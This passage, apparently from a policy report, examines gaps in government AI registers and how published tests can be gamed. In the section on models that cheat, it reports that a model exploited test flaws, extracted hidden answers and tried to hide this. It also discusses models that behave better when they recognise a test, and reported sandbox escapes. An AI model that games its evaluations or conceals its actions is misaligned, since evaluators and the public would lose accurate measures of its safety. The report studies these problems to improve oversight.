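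Whether an entry gained or lost information from one year to the next depended mainly on the agency. In 2024, the Justice Department left the question about personal data blank for every entry that required an answer; in 2025, it answered the question for every such entry. The VA did nearly the reverse. In 2024, it described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in detail and listed race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the inputs. In 2025, it left those fields blank, though nothing in the inventory suggests that the tool had changed.

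The budget office also removed questions. In 2024, it asked whether information such as performance measures and intended use was available for review within the agency. Agencies reported complete documentation for only 17.2% of entries, limited documentation for 31.9% and none for 16.3%. Despite these results, the 2025 inventory dropped the question, along with one on whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. Commercial products moved to a separate file that describes each agency's use of them in general terms. Of the 45 agencies in that file, 37 named Microsoft Copilot, but the file does not cover the data or oversight involved in any particular use.

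The inventories did improve on some questions, though these were easy to answer and unlikely to embarrass anyone. Agencies named the AI technique in 44.4% of entries in 2023 and in 99.3% in 2025, when they could choose from a fixed list. Where agencies had to state who developed the tool, the share of entries missing this information fell from about one in five to under 3%.

### The April 2026 deadline

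Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum risk practices to their high-impact tools or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports the results of asking 28 agencies what they had done.

The VA made the biggest change. It filled in the nine risk fields for its 90 deployed high-impact tools, and retired another four or moved them back to the pre-deployment stage, where the duties do not apply. Those numbers add up to the 94 entries that Das and colleagues had found blank in the budget office's file. If no other agency changed its answers, the share of entries with no answer on potential impacts would fall from 45% to about 4%. However, a completed field can still be uninformative, as the Justice Department's stock answers were.

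Other agencies reclassified tools as not high-impact, which ended the duty to report on them. The Energy Department did this with its two deployed high-impact tools, both versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records-management system, and had not met all the requirements for its one remaining deployed high-impact tool. These reclassifications came around the deadline, but they may well have been right, since an office assistant or a filing system does not obviously determine anyone's rights.

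Some claims of compliance did not match the published record. NASA said its one high-impact tool had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as not completed. The State Department's inventory included no information on an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact tools. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every tool that did not comply, and listed one high-impact tool, which removes personal details from documents.

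The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security (DHS) had posted no update. FedScoop reported no penalty for any of them. According to Das and colleagues, DHS did publish a revised inventory in July 2026, in which it retired four tools. One was the Hurricane Score, which officials used when deciding how strict a person's requirements should be. In 2024, DHS had said the score could be biased and that people could contest the outcome. In 2025, it mentioned only false positives and said the law barred an appeal.

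Formal waivers were rare. In the clearest example, the Energy Department excused a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, even though it classed the tool as not high-impact. Reclassifying a tool is easier than renewing a waiver every year.

### Registers in other countries

American inventories have many blanks partly because they have many fields. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) collected 8,368 records from national registers and international lists covering 72 countries. They sorted the registers' fields into 23 common ones, such as the responsible organisation, the data used and the risks, and recorded separately whether a register had each field and how often agencies filled it in.

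The American inventory had the lowest average completion rate, 54.9%, but it covered 21 of the 23 fields. Argentina's register was 100% complete but covered only five. By a rough calculation, the average American entry therefore had 11 or 12 completed fields, while an Argentine entry had five. Ranking governments by completion rate would favor the one that asked for the least information.

Few registers had fields for the information an affected person would need most. Only the American one had a field for appeals. Two registers had a field for risks, two for the legal basis and two for outside evaluation. Without these fields, even diligent officials could not have recorded the information consistently in the other registers.

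Even a complete register of published tools may omit many others that exist. Das and Guha compared the British register with Public Sector Tech Watch, a European list of government technology projects. The register had 133 records and the European list had 135 British ones, but only six matched. Neither list is close to complete, though the gap does not show how many entries are missing, because the lists define their subject differently and the matching was cautious.

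Britain offers good evidence that a mandate increases publication. The transparency standard dates from November 2021, and departments had to follow it from early 2024. In May 2025, the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reported 59 published records, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. Only six had appeared in the well over two years before that, when use was mostly voluntary. The total had reached 133 by mid-2026, according to Das and Guha. The mandate may not explain all of the increase. Some of the new records came from councils and devolved governments, which it does not bind, and a central team was helping departments to publish.

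British entries also have almost all their fields filled in, but a complete entry can still lack test scores, as GOV.UK Chat's does.

Australia's simpler duty has produced patchier results. In November 2025, Pan, Gong and colleagues searched the websites of 173 public bodies that had to publish a statement about their AI use (*The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*, 2026). They found statements from 101 bodies and none from the other 72 (42%), more than a year after the policy came out. They counted only documents with a title close to "AI Transparency Statement", so they may have missed a few.

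The statements were short, with a median of 498 words, and hard to read. By a standard formula based on word and sentence length, the median statement required some college education. The researchers also had GPT-5 judge the wording, and it found that none of the 101 statements used consistently simple words. A human expert who checked ten of these assessments mostly agreed. Other Australian government documents did only slightly better, so the problem is partly how officials write in general.

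Every statement discussed compliance with rules, usually several times, but only 41% defined AI. An agency's definition can affect what it discloses. The Australian Taxation Office does not count rules-based analytics as AI, so its statement could omit a scoring rule that was derived from data and then fixed. Services Australia, which pays benefits, stated that it does not use AI to process claims and that humans make the final decisions. This is useful, but the statements generally did not describe how human review works or how often reviewers intervene.

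*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines all 409 entries in Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025. The entries came from 42 of the government's more than 200 organisations, though some of the others may use no AI. Nearly a quarter of the entries (24.4%) did not specify the data behind the system, and few explained how staff learned to interpret its outputs or recognise its mistakes. Officials described many systems as ways to improve speed and productivity, without mentioning that the systems could make errors.

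Germany is a useful comparison because it has no mandatory national register. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) assessed two voluntary platforms there against a checklist based on a proposal for such a register. The main platform for public administration, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten, listed 115 active systems in May 2026. Its fields for data protection assessments were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no explanation on the platform.

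### Why so much is missing

Weak sanctions are the most obvious explanation for poor compliance, and the evidence partly supports it. Australia's policy has no specific penalty, and more than two-fifths of the bodies published nothing. In the United States, earlier research cited by Das and colleagues found that about half or more of the agencies had not published the required inventory, and that 15 of the 20 inventories government auditors checked in 2023 had missing or inaccurate data. The VA then filled in hundreds of blank fields around a deadline after which it risked having to stop using the tools. Britain is a partial counterexample because its policy states no penalty, yet publication grew quickly once departments had to take part.

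Penalties can also lead American agencies to classify their tools less honestly, because the agencies decide for themselves which tools are covered. A stronger penalty would give them more reason to put a doubtful case in a lower category, unless someone else reviewed the decision.

Staff time is less of an obstacle to disclosure than agencies might claim. British guidance estimates three to five hours per entry, so Britain's 133 records took about 400 to 665 hours, or 11 to 18 weeks of one official's time. If each of the 3,611 American entries took as long, they would occupy six to ten officials for a year, which is a small amount of work for a whole government. The Government Digital Service has since revised its template so that teams need fewer drafts, though it has not said how many hours this saves.

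The estimate covers only the writing, and most of the work comes before that. An official can copy down the result of a bias test in a minute, but in Amsterdam it took reporters and city staff eight months to test one model properly. Agencies may also lack people who can run such tests. Brookings found that only about 3% of the federal government's technical job adverts since 2016 mentioned AI skills. A shortage of time or skilled staff is therefore a plausible reason for missing answers that require testing. It is a poor explanation for the VA's failure to say whether a tool used personal data, since the VA had reported that a year earlier.

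Dependence on vendors could leave an agency with nothing to report. According to Brookings, contractors helped develop 72% of the deployed American tools whose development agencies described. In Canada, outside vendors built 38.1% of the registered systems, and Microsoft alone supplied 46. Some Canadian entries for commercial products contain very little information about the data. An agency that uses a vendor's model may not know what data the developer trained it on.

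But buying from a vendor cannot explain why an agency fails to say whether its own staff have been trained or how a claimant can appeal, and those answers were among the scarcest in the registers. A better test of the vendor's role would compare tools an agency bought with tools it built itself. The linked American data record each tool's source and show which fields in its entry were left blank, so researchers could run that comparison.

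The remaining explanation is that publication makes officials less candid. Officials who know that journalists, campaigners and opposing lawyers will read a document have a reason to leave out their doubts. If they do, publication could also make the document less useful internally, because managers who rely on an impact assessment would get the same sanitised version. The argument is strongest for impact assessments and incident logs, which are valuable only if their authors admit what could go wrong or already has.

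Several entries fit the argument. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check left out the pilot that contradicted it. DHS stopped mentioning bias in the Hurricane Score, and the Justice Department used stock sentences that a lawyer might write to avoid admissions. Each case has other possible explanations, such as haste or a change of administration. Comparing public documents cannot show which explanation is right, because an author who hides a risk may write the same sentence as one who never looked for it. Researchers would need to compare the published text with the internal record. Britain would be a good place to try this, since departments there may complete a full record and publish a redacted one.

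The blank answers do not fit the candour argument well. Officials worried about embarrassment would skip the awkward questions and answer the harmless ones, but the VA also stopped saying whether many of its tools had a routine security approval, which it had disclosed before. When a whole department starts or stops answering at once, the cause is more likely to be an instruction from the centre or a different reading of the form.

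Some evidence also suggests that writing for a register helps officials think through their systems. Esther Nieuwenhuizen's 2024 study of Dutch registers, which Peljto and colleagues summarise, found that registration made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. The registers were much less useful to the public, because more than half of municipalities had registered nothing and only 5% of entries included an assessment of fundamental rights.

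### Proposed remedies and the attempts so far

Das and colleagues want every tool to have a public identifier that stays the same when the agency renames the tool or moves it to another bureau. They also want each inventory to keep earlier answers visible and list every change to the questions. A reader could then quickly see that the VA had once named the inputs to its Care Assessment Needs Score.

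The United States has tried identifiers without enforcing them. FedScoop reports that agencies are supposed to maintain them, but about a fifth of the 2025 entries had none. The formats also differed so much between years that Das and colleagues could not use them to match any entries. The budget office publishes the combined files on GitHub, which records every edit to a file, but each year has its own collection and nothing connects an entry to its predecessor.

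A second proposal would require agencies to give a reason whenever a tool enters or leaves a risk category. They would name the office responsible, cite its evidence, and say whether the tool, the criteria or only the record had changed. The "presumed but not" category was a limited trial of this idea, and its 109 justifications contained only 69 different texts, so some were repeated. Someone would therefore need to be able to reject bad reasons. The budget office could do this, because it already collects the inventories.

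Das and colleagues also recommend that public files distinguish an overdue answer from one that is pending, no longer required or withheld by law. Britain already asks officials to explain blank fields, and its entries are nearly complete, which suggests that this works, at least for a form that doesn't ask for test scores. The researchers also recommend that agencies describe human oversight by reporting when the review happens, what evidence the reviewer sees, whether the reviewer can reject the output, and how much time and training the reviewer has.

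Das and Guha propose a small compulsory core for registers, consisting of an identifier, the responsible organisation, the stage of development and the date of the last update. Governments could add optional modules on matters such as risk, evaluation and appeals. This would make registers easier to compare, but a government could still skip any module that might embarrass it.

Canada's second AI register is due by the end of 2026 and will replace the first, which lists 409 systems. If the new register has no persistent identifiers and no record of changes, researchers will have to match those systems to its entries by name.

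## Gaming of published tests

Register entries rarely contain test results. Adding them would raise an objection that does not apply to the other fields, because anyone who knows exactly how a test works may be able to game it by raising the score without improving what it measures. A vendor could train its chatbot on the questions an agency plans to ask, and a claimant who knew a fraud model's warning signs could leave them off her form. If people do this often, the published results will mislead the public.

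### What an agency can publish, and who can exploit it

A test has a goal, a method, a set of items, a pass mark and results. An agency can publish any of these without the others, and different people can exploit each one. The examples in the table come from the invented benefits chatbot.

| Part of the test | Example | Who could game it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Claimants get correct advice on whether they qualify | Almost nobody, since a vendor that works toward the goal is improving the chatbot |
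| Method | Staff mark each answer against an ideal answer | A vendor could train the chatbot to write in the style that markers prefer |
| Items | The 500 questions and their ideal answers | A vendor could train the chatbot on them, or the model could pick them up from the web during training |
| Pass mark | 95% of answers correct | A vendor could stop work at 95%, and an agency could lower the mark after a bad result |
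| Results | 93% correct overall, 81% on disability benefits | A vendor could keep submitting slightly different versions until one got lucky |

Unlike vendors and agencies, claimants gain nothing when a system scores well on a test. They can only change the facts the system uses to judge them. For the invented fraud-risk model, a dishonest claimant would want the list of inputs and the threshold, but would have little use for the error rates.

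### When announcing the items helps

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compared school exams to the policing of speed limits. Suppose the police can watch only a few roads. If they announce which ones, drivers slow down there and speed everywhere else. If they keep the list secret, drivers risk a fine on every road and may slow down on all of them. But if that risk is too small to deter anyone, drivers speed everywhere, and the police would do better to announce the list. Lazear concluded that teachers should announce exactly what an exam will cover when students find learning difficult, and be vaguer when students learn easily.

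The same reasoning applies to a vendor. Suppose a chatbot could have 100 faults, the agency tests for 20 of them, and the vendor pays a penalty of 10 for each fault the agency finds. If the test items are secret, each fault has a 20% chance of being in the test, so leaving it unfixed costs the vendor 2 on average. The vendor therefore fixes all 100 faults if each repair costs 1, and none if each repair costs 5. If the agency publishes the items, an unfixed fault costs 10 if it is on the list and nothing if it is not. The vendor then fixes the 20 listed faults at either repair cost and ignores the other 80.

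An agency that does not know the cost of a repair can split the test, publishing ten items and keeping ten secret. The vendor then fixes the ten published faults. Each of the other 90 faults has a one-in-nine chance of being in the secret part, so leaving it unrepaired costs the vendor 1.11 on average, just enough to justify a repair that costs 1.

| Test design | Faults fixed if a repair costs 1 | Faults fixed if a repair costs 5 |
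|---|---|---|
| 20 secret items | 100 | 0 |
| 20 published items | 20 | 20 |
| 10 published and 10 secret items | 100 | 10 |

These results depend on several assumptions. The vendor knows about all 100 faults, cares only about penalties and repair costs, and treats a 20% chance of losing 10 as equal to losing 2. All the faults do equal harm, the test never misses a fault it covers, and each repair fixes only one fault.

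Some of these assumptions are unrealistic for a language model. Training a chatbot to answer one question about the savings limit will probably improve its answers to similar questions, so publishing the items could do more good than the example suggests. If some faults are much worse than others, the agency could publish tests for those faults and make sure the vendor fixes them. Secret items work only if the agency is open about the goal, because the vendor cannot fix faults that it does not know the agency cares about.

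An agency could instead raise the penalty and keep the test items secret. With a penalty of 30, an unfixed fault costs the vendor 6 on average, more than the repair cost of 5, so the vendor fixes all 100 faults. Public contracts limit how much an agency can raise the penalty. For instance, the General Services Administration's clause caps what a vendor can owe for decommissioning.

### Secret models in bank stress tests

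Bank regulators have argued about this problem for years. In a stress test, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, uses its own models to estimate how much a large bank would lose in a severe recession. The result helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. In 2016 Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned that full disclosure of the models "would permit firms to game the system" by taking risks that the models measure badly. Banks complained that secrecy could make them fail the test despite their best efforts to prepare.

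*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) analyses this trade-off mathematically. In its model, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, but the regulator has only a noisy estimate. The bank always prefers the risky asset because other people bear part of the cost of a crisis. The regulator wants the bank to buy the risky asset only if it would be worth enough in a crisis. The bank fails the test if it buys the risky asset and the regulator's estimate is below the pass mark.

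If the regulator reveals a passing estimate in advance, the bank buys the asset even when it knows the estimate is too high. Keeping the estimate secret stops this but can make the bank too cautious. Suppose the risky asset would earn the bank an extra $0.70 if it passes the test and cost it $1 if it fails. The bank will buy the asset only if it has at least a 59% chance of passing, the point at which the expected gain (0.59 × $0.70) roughly equals the expected loss (0.41 × $1). If a socially useful loan has only a 50% chance of passing, the bank won't make it.

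The regulator can correct this without revealing anything, by lowering the pass mark until a loan that is only just good enough for society has a 59% chance of passing. Worse loans are less likely to pass, so the bank still avoids them. Leitner and Williams found that full secrecy with an easier test is better than full disclosure, provided the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

The result has exceptions. Telling the bank only whether the estimate is above or below a cutoff can be better than full secrecy, for example if banks are very willing to take risks. In a 2020 draft, Leitner and Williams also showed that full disclosure can be better than secrecy if banks differ greatly and the regulator must apply the same pass mark to all of them. An agency that buys from both large developers and small resellers may be in a similar position.

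Vendors, like banks, could become too cautious. A vendor that feared an unknown test on disability questions might make the benefits chatbot refuse all such questions. An agency could reduce this risk by counting needless refusals as faults and publishing that rule.

The Fed has steadily disclosed more about its stress test models. Until 2018 it gave only a broad description of them, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). From 2019 it released more about certain equations and variables, and showed how the models worked on hypothetical loan portfolios. In late 2025 it proposed publishing the equations, variables, assumptions and reasons behind the models, according to findknowdo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained that the existing tests had too little transparency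 and no meaningful appeals process, according to American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models*.

The Fed's board approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed must now invite public comment every year on the test scenarios and on material changes to the models. The rules are largely the same as the 2025 proposals, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, and settle which models the Fed will use in 2027. Governor Michael Barr opposed the rules, arguing that they would significantly weaken the stress test and leave regulators relying on a test that lacked credibility.

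It is too early to know whether Barr is right. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve froze banks' stress-test capital requirements until 2027 so that it could consider comments on the models (Federal Reserve, 2026). Banks therefore could not reduce those requirements by gaming the 2026 test. Even from 2027, gaming may be hard to detect, because a bank that has moved its risks to where the models do not measure them will appear to have done well.

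### A coding benchmark in the training data

AI developers have more direct experience of what happens to published test items. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers then used widely to compare coding models. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, each problem comes from a real bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model writes a fix, which a program then tests.

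OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) recommended that developers stop using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining problems were too hard or broken. It audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions. According to Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), the tests for 35.5% of the audited problems required specific function names that the instructions never mentioned, and the tests for 18.8% checked for unrelated features.

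About 82 of the problems, or 16% of the set, were flawed, so a model that solved every problem correctly could have scored well below 100%.

OpenAI also found evidence that leading models had been trained on the solutions. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reproduced some of the original fixes exactly. This contamination can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because developers train models on huge amounts of public text and code. *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed* (Moen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world software development.

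Publishing the set made its flawed tests easier to find, but did not cause the flaws. Anyone could open a problem and check whether its tests were fair. Epoch AI also reviewed the set and now labels it "Flawed".

Releasing the benchmark contributed to the contamination, but the projects' programmers had already put their fixes on the public web, so a model could have learned them even if OpenAI had never released the benchmark. Writing new problems and keeping them secret would have given more protection than keeping a list of 500 public problems secret.

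OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which draws on more varied projects. Models that had scored about 70% on the old set scored about 23% on the public part of the new one. Memorised answers may not explain the whole difference, because the new set contains different problems, which may be harder.

An agency could easily repeat this mistake. If it built the benefits chatbot's test from the questions and answers on its own website, the vendor's model would probably have been trained on all of them. The agency could instead write new cases that combine several rules, such as one about a claimant who has savings, works part-time and has just separated from a partner.

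### Models that cheat or recognise a test

Sometimes a model games a test while taking it. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its usual agent software.

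Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a rule-breaking attempt as a failure, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When METR counted those attempts as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the higher figure is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable. METR did not consider the lower figure a sound measurement either.

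According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited flaws in the test software, extracted answers it was not supposed to see and tried to hide what it had done. Published answers do not explain this behaviour, and keeping more documents secret would not have given METR the more secure environment it needed.

Publication was useful here because METR showed how much the result depended on the scoring rule. A vendor trying to impress buyers could quote 270 hours, while a critic could quote 11.3 hours. An agency that publishes results for an AI agent should therefore also publish how it counted cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account, so it is not completely independent, but it still includes a finding that embarrasses the company.

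A model can also distort a test by behaving better when it recognises that it is being tested. The ability to recognise tests is called evaluation awareness. The latest evidence is that Anthropic's 5.2 models said unusually often that they suspected they were being tested. Counting such remarks measures awareness imperfectly, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention a suspicion without acting on it.

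A chatbot's ability to recognise tests could make its measured failure rate misleading. Suppose that the benefits chatbot gives harmful advice in 4% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of the test conversations, the agency will measure a failure rate of 2%. If the next version recognises three-quarters of them, the measured rate will fall to 1%, although claimants will still get harmful advice in 4% of conversations.

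This is a reason to be cautious about the sharp fall in sandbox escapes that Anthropic reported between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2. The fall may reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both. The published result does not show that test recognition caused it.

Publishing test items can make a model more likely to detect that it is being tested, since it may recognise wording it read in training. But unpublished tests can also look artificial. Most of Anthropic's sandbox scenarios were impossible to solve without escaping, which could itself have revealed to a model that it was being tested. The agency could make its chatbot test more realistic by using real questions from claimants, with personal details removed. Their spelling mistakes and missing facts would make the test harder to recognise.

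### Agencies that choose whom to test

Agencies have their own reasons to game results, since a bad score can embarrass officials or delay a launch. A study of schools suggests that agencies can do this without knowing any of the test questions in advance.

*Testing, Crime and Punishment* (Figlio, 2005) examined 41,803 school incidents in which two students were suspended and both had test scores from the previous year. Schools tended to punish the lower-scoring student more harshly throughout the year, but the gap grew substantially around the state exams, and only in the grades that had to take them. Figlio concluded that schools were using suspensions to change who sat the exam. Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented this.

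A benefits agency could do something similar by testing its chatbot only on simple claims, or by sending confused callers to human staff during the trial. It could also reclassify a system to avoid testing, or choose a flattering measure. Amsterdam's four measures of wrong flags show how much that choice can matter. Publishing the method reduces gaming by agencies more often than it causes it, because readers can check which claimants the agency tested and whether it changed the pass mark.

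### The British benefits model

Governments worry most about gaming when a system looks for fraud. The Dutch government kept the SyRI risk model secret because it feared gaming. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has made a similar argument about its model for Universal Credit advances, which are early payments to people who cannot cover their bills while waiting for their first benefit payment. According to DWP's register entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model scores each request for fraud risk before DWP pays it.

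The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) told Parliament that it would not publish the results of its machine-learning trials because fraudsters could use the information (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*). Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, later obtained a redacted fairness analysis through a freedom of information request. The analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but DWP saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

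Whether the redaction was justified depends on what a reader could do with the missing details. Suppose a fairness table showed that the model referred older people more often than younger ones. An ordinary claimant could not use this, because DWP already knows her age. A criminal applying with stolen identities could use it, by choosing younger victims. The risk of organised fraud is therefore some reason to redact, but it does not justify hiding every figure. DWP could publish the size of a disparity without publishing the model's inputs or threshold.

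DWP's later conduct also weakens the case for secrecy. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning. In response, DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. DWP then released its *Fairness assessment including statistical analysis of the Universal Credit advances machine learning*. The assessment covers April 2024 to March 2025 and includes statistics on groups with legally protected characteristics. DWP judged the continued use of the model reasonable and proportionate. It evidently decided that it could publish a good deal about group differences without making the model useless.

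Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that DWP has heavily redacted operational details about how it collects, processes and shares data. Some of those details might reveal which records the model checks, so the gaming argument is more plausible for them. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that DWP also went to court to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

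DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024 to 2025, an average of about £570 each. A fraudster who found a reliable way past the model could use it many times, but a wrongly flagged claimant may have to wait for money that she needs for food or rent. DWP could test its argument by checking whether advances fraud changed after it published the fairness assessment, particularly in the groups that the model referred less often, according to the assessment.

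### Inputs that are hard to fake

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, call blanket claims about gaming "over-blown". They argue that people can game a decision-making system only in a narrow range of situations, even when its operator discloses a lot. They recommend checking how closely an input tracks what the agency wants to know, how easily people can change it, and whether changing it would lead to a wrong decision.

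To see how these factors work together, suppose the invented fraud-risk model's inputs include missing payslips, the hour someone applied, and the number of claims paid into the same bank account.

Disclosing that missing payslips raise a claimant's score would mostly help the agency. Honest claimants would send their payslips, and their scores would rightly fall. Some dishonest claimants might send forged ones, but forgery takes effort and the agency can check with the employer.

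The hour of application is much easier to change. If the model flagged claims made at 3 a.m. as suspicious, a fraudster who knew this could apply at noon. But the agency should probably not use that input, because shift workers and parents of young babies also apply at night. Keeping such a weak input secret would make it harder for fraudsters to evade, but would also shield it from legitimate criticism.

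The limit on claims paid into one bank account is the best candidate for secrecy. Dozens of claims paid into one account are strong evidence of organised fraud, and a gang that knew the limit could spread its claims over more accounts. That would take time and money but could still lead the agency to pay false claims. The agency could publish that it looks for links between claims and keep the exact limit secret.

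Even a secret limit may not stay secret for long. Suppose the agency holds any claim with a monthly rent above a limit between £0 and £1,000. A gang could file a claim for £500, then try £250 if the agency held it or £750 if it didn't. After seven claims, the gang would know the limit to within about £8. A real score combines many inputs, so finding the limits would take more claims, but a gang can file many, while an honest claimant usually files one. Secrecy therefore tends to hinder organised criminals less than it hinders honest people who want to understand a decision.

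Cofone and Strandburg argue mainly from an analysis of how decisions work, and they do not measure how often people game published systems. Their argument is a good reason to reject automatic secrecy, but it does not prove that any particular input is safe to publish. An agency would still have to review its inputs one by one.

### Held-out tests with published results

An agency can prevent much of the gaming by vendors and models if it keeps the test items secret and publishes everything else. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has tested face recognition software this way for years.

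NIST (2020) publishes an interface that every program must use. Developers submit their software in a compiled form that NIST can run but cannot read. NIST runs the software on photographs that it keeps on its own premises and publishes the accuracy results next to each developer's name, so buyers can compare the products while the developers' methods and NIST's photographs stay secret.

One round used more than 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people, according to NIST. Machine Design reports that in the best results, 0.2% of searches failed to find a matching face that was in the database, down from 4% in 2014 and 5% in 2010. The developers never had the photographs, so they could not have improved their results by memorising them. The improvement came as developers adopted a newer type of machine learning.

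Published results also revealed a problem that vendors might have preferred to keep quiet. In December 2019, NIST reported that most of the nearly 200 algorithms it had tested, from nearly 100 developers, differed in accuracy between demographic groups. People could learn this and ask vendors about it without seeing the photographs.

When NIST moved to continuous testing, it also limited each developer to one submission every 120 days, according to Identity Week's *NIST to hold new round of face recognition algorithm evaluation*. The limit matters because a developer can learn from results even if it never sees a test item. Suppose a chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly and takes a 400-question test. Chance alone will usually move its score by about 1.5 percentage points. If the vendor submits 50 equally good versions in a year, the highest score will average about 93.4%, compared with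 about 91.3% if it can submit only three.

Agencies would find it harder to keep test questions secret when testing a rented language model. NIST runs face recognition software on its own computers, so the test photographs never leave NIST. A commercial chatbot usually runs on the vendor's computers, so the agency has to send the vendor its questions. The contract can forbid the vendor to keep them, but the agency may have no way to check. The agency could run the model on a government server, if the vendor agrees, or use each set of questions only once.

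The main drawback of a held-out test is that outsiders cannot check its items. SWE-bench Verified had many unfair tests, but the public could examine them. If the benefits agency's secret test had wrong ideal answers, the published score would look just as precise, and outsiders could not find the mistake. For GOV.UK Chat, neither the questions nor the scores were published, so readers may have little to assess.

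An agency can reduce this problem by letting an independent auditor read the whole test and by publishing a few sample questions. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the questions and ideal answers before testing starts. When the agency later releases the questions and answers, anyone can check them against the fingerprint to confirm that it did not change them after seeing the results.

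Questions also go out of date. If the savings limit changes, a chatbot that gives the new figure would fail an old question. The agency has to keep writing new questions, which takes staff time and makes it harder to compare scores from different years. Reusing some old questions in each new test would make comparison easier, but those questions would have more chances to leak.

The test can also depend too heavily on one organisation. NIST once paused its face and iris tests for a system upgrade, according to Biometric Update's *Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE)*. During such a pause, nobody else can run the same test because only NIST has the photographs.

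Test questions are still useful after the agency retires them. If it publishes last year's questions and writes new ones of similar difficulty, it can compare a chatbot's scores on the two sets. A score of 96% on the published questions and 88% on the new ones would suggest that the chatbot had learned particular answers. The gap would give the agency a rough measure of how much publication had distorted the test, and outsiders could check the old questions for mistakes.

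## Security risks and the grounds for withholding documents

People who game a fraud model change what they tell the agency, but an attacker may try to break into the system, steal the data behind it or make it ignore its instructions. Officials often cite this danger when they withhold a document. Whether they are right depends on the document, because some would help an attacker much more than others.

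| Document | What an attacker could learn | What limits the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Model specification | Which requests the model should refuse | Anyone who can use the model can find this out by asking |
| System prompt | The exact wording of the agency's instructions and the names of connected tools | Users can often work out much of it from the answers |
| Model or system card | Which kinds of attack worked in the developer's tests | Many developers already publish cards, usually without working examples |
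| Evaluation report | How often each kind of attack succeeded on this system | Success rates alone do not show how to carry out an attack |
| Impact assessment | Which personal data the system uses | It has few technical details |
| Incident log | Which faults have already caused harm | A fault is of little use after the agency repairs it |
| Safety case | Which safeguard the others depend on | The safeguard may be strong even when attackers know about it |
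| Register entry | That the system exists, who supplies it and what it is for | Contract notices often give the same facts |

The safety case may be the most sensitive document in the table, even if it contains no code, because it shows how the protections fit together and therefore which one an attacker would most need to defeat. If the safety case for the invented benefits chatbot relied on a single filter to keep strangers away from claimants' records, an attacker who read it would know to target that filter.

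### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a set of rules for military ciphers. One rule was that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured its method. Only the key, which the correspondents could change at any time, had to stay secret. Engineers now apply this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, to computer systems in general.

The principle is practical because a system's design is likely to leak and can take years to replace. Programmers, suppliers and former employees all know the design, whereas few people need to know a password, and an agency can change a password in minutes. An agency can follow the principle and still keep its design private as an extra obstacle, as long as the system would be safe without that secrecy.

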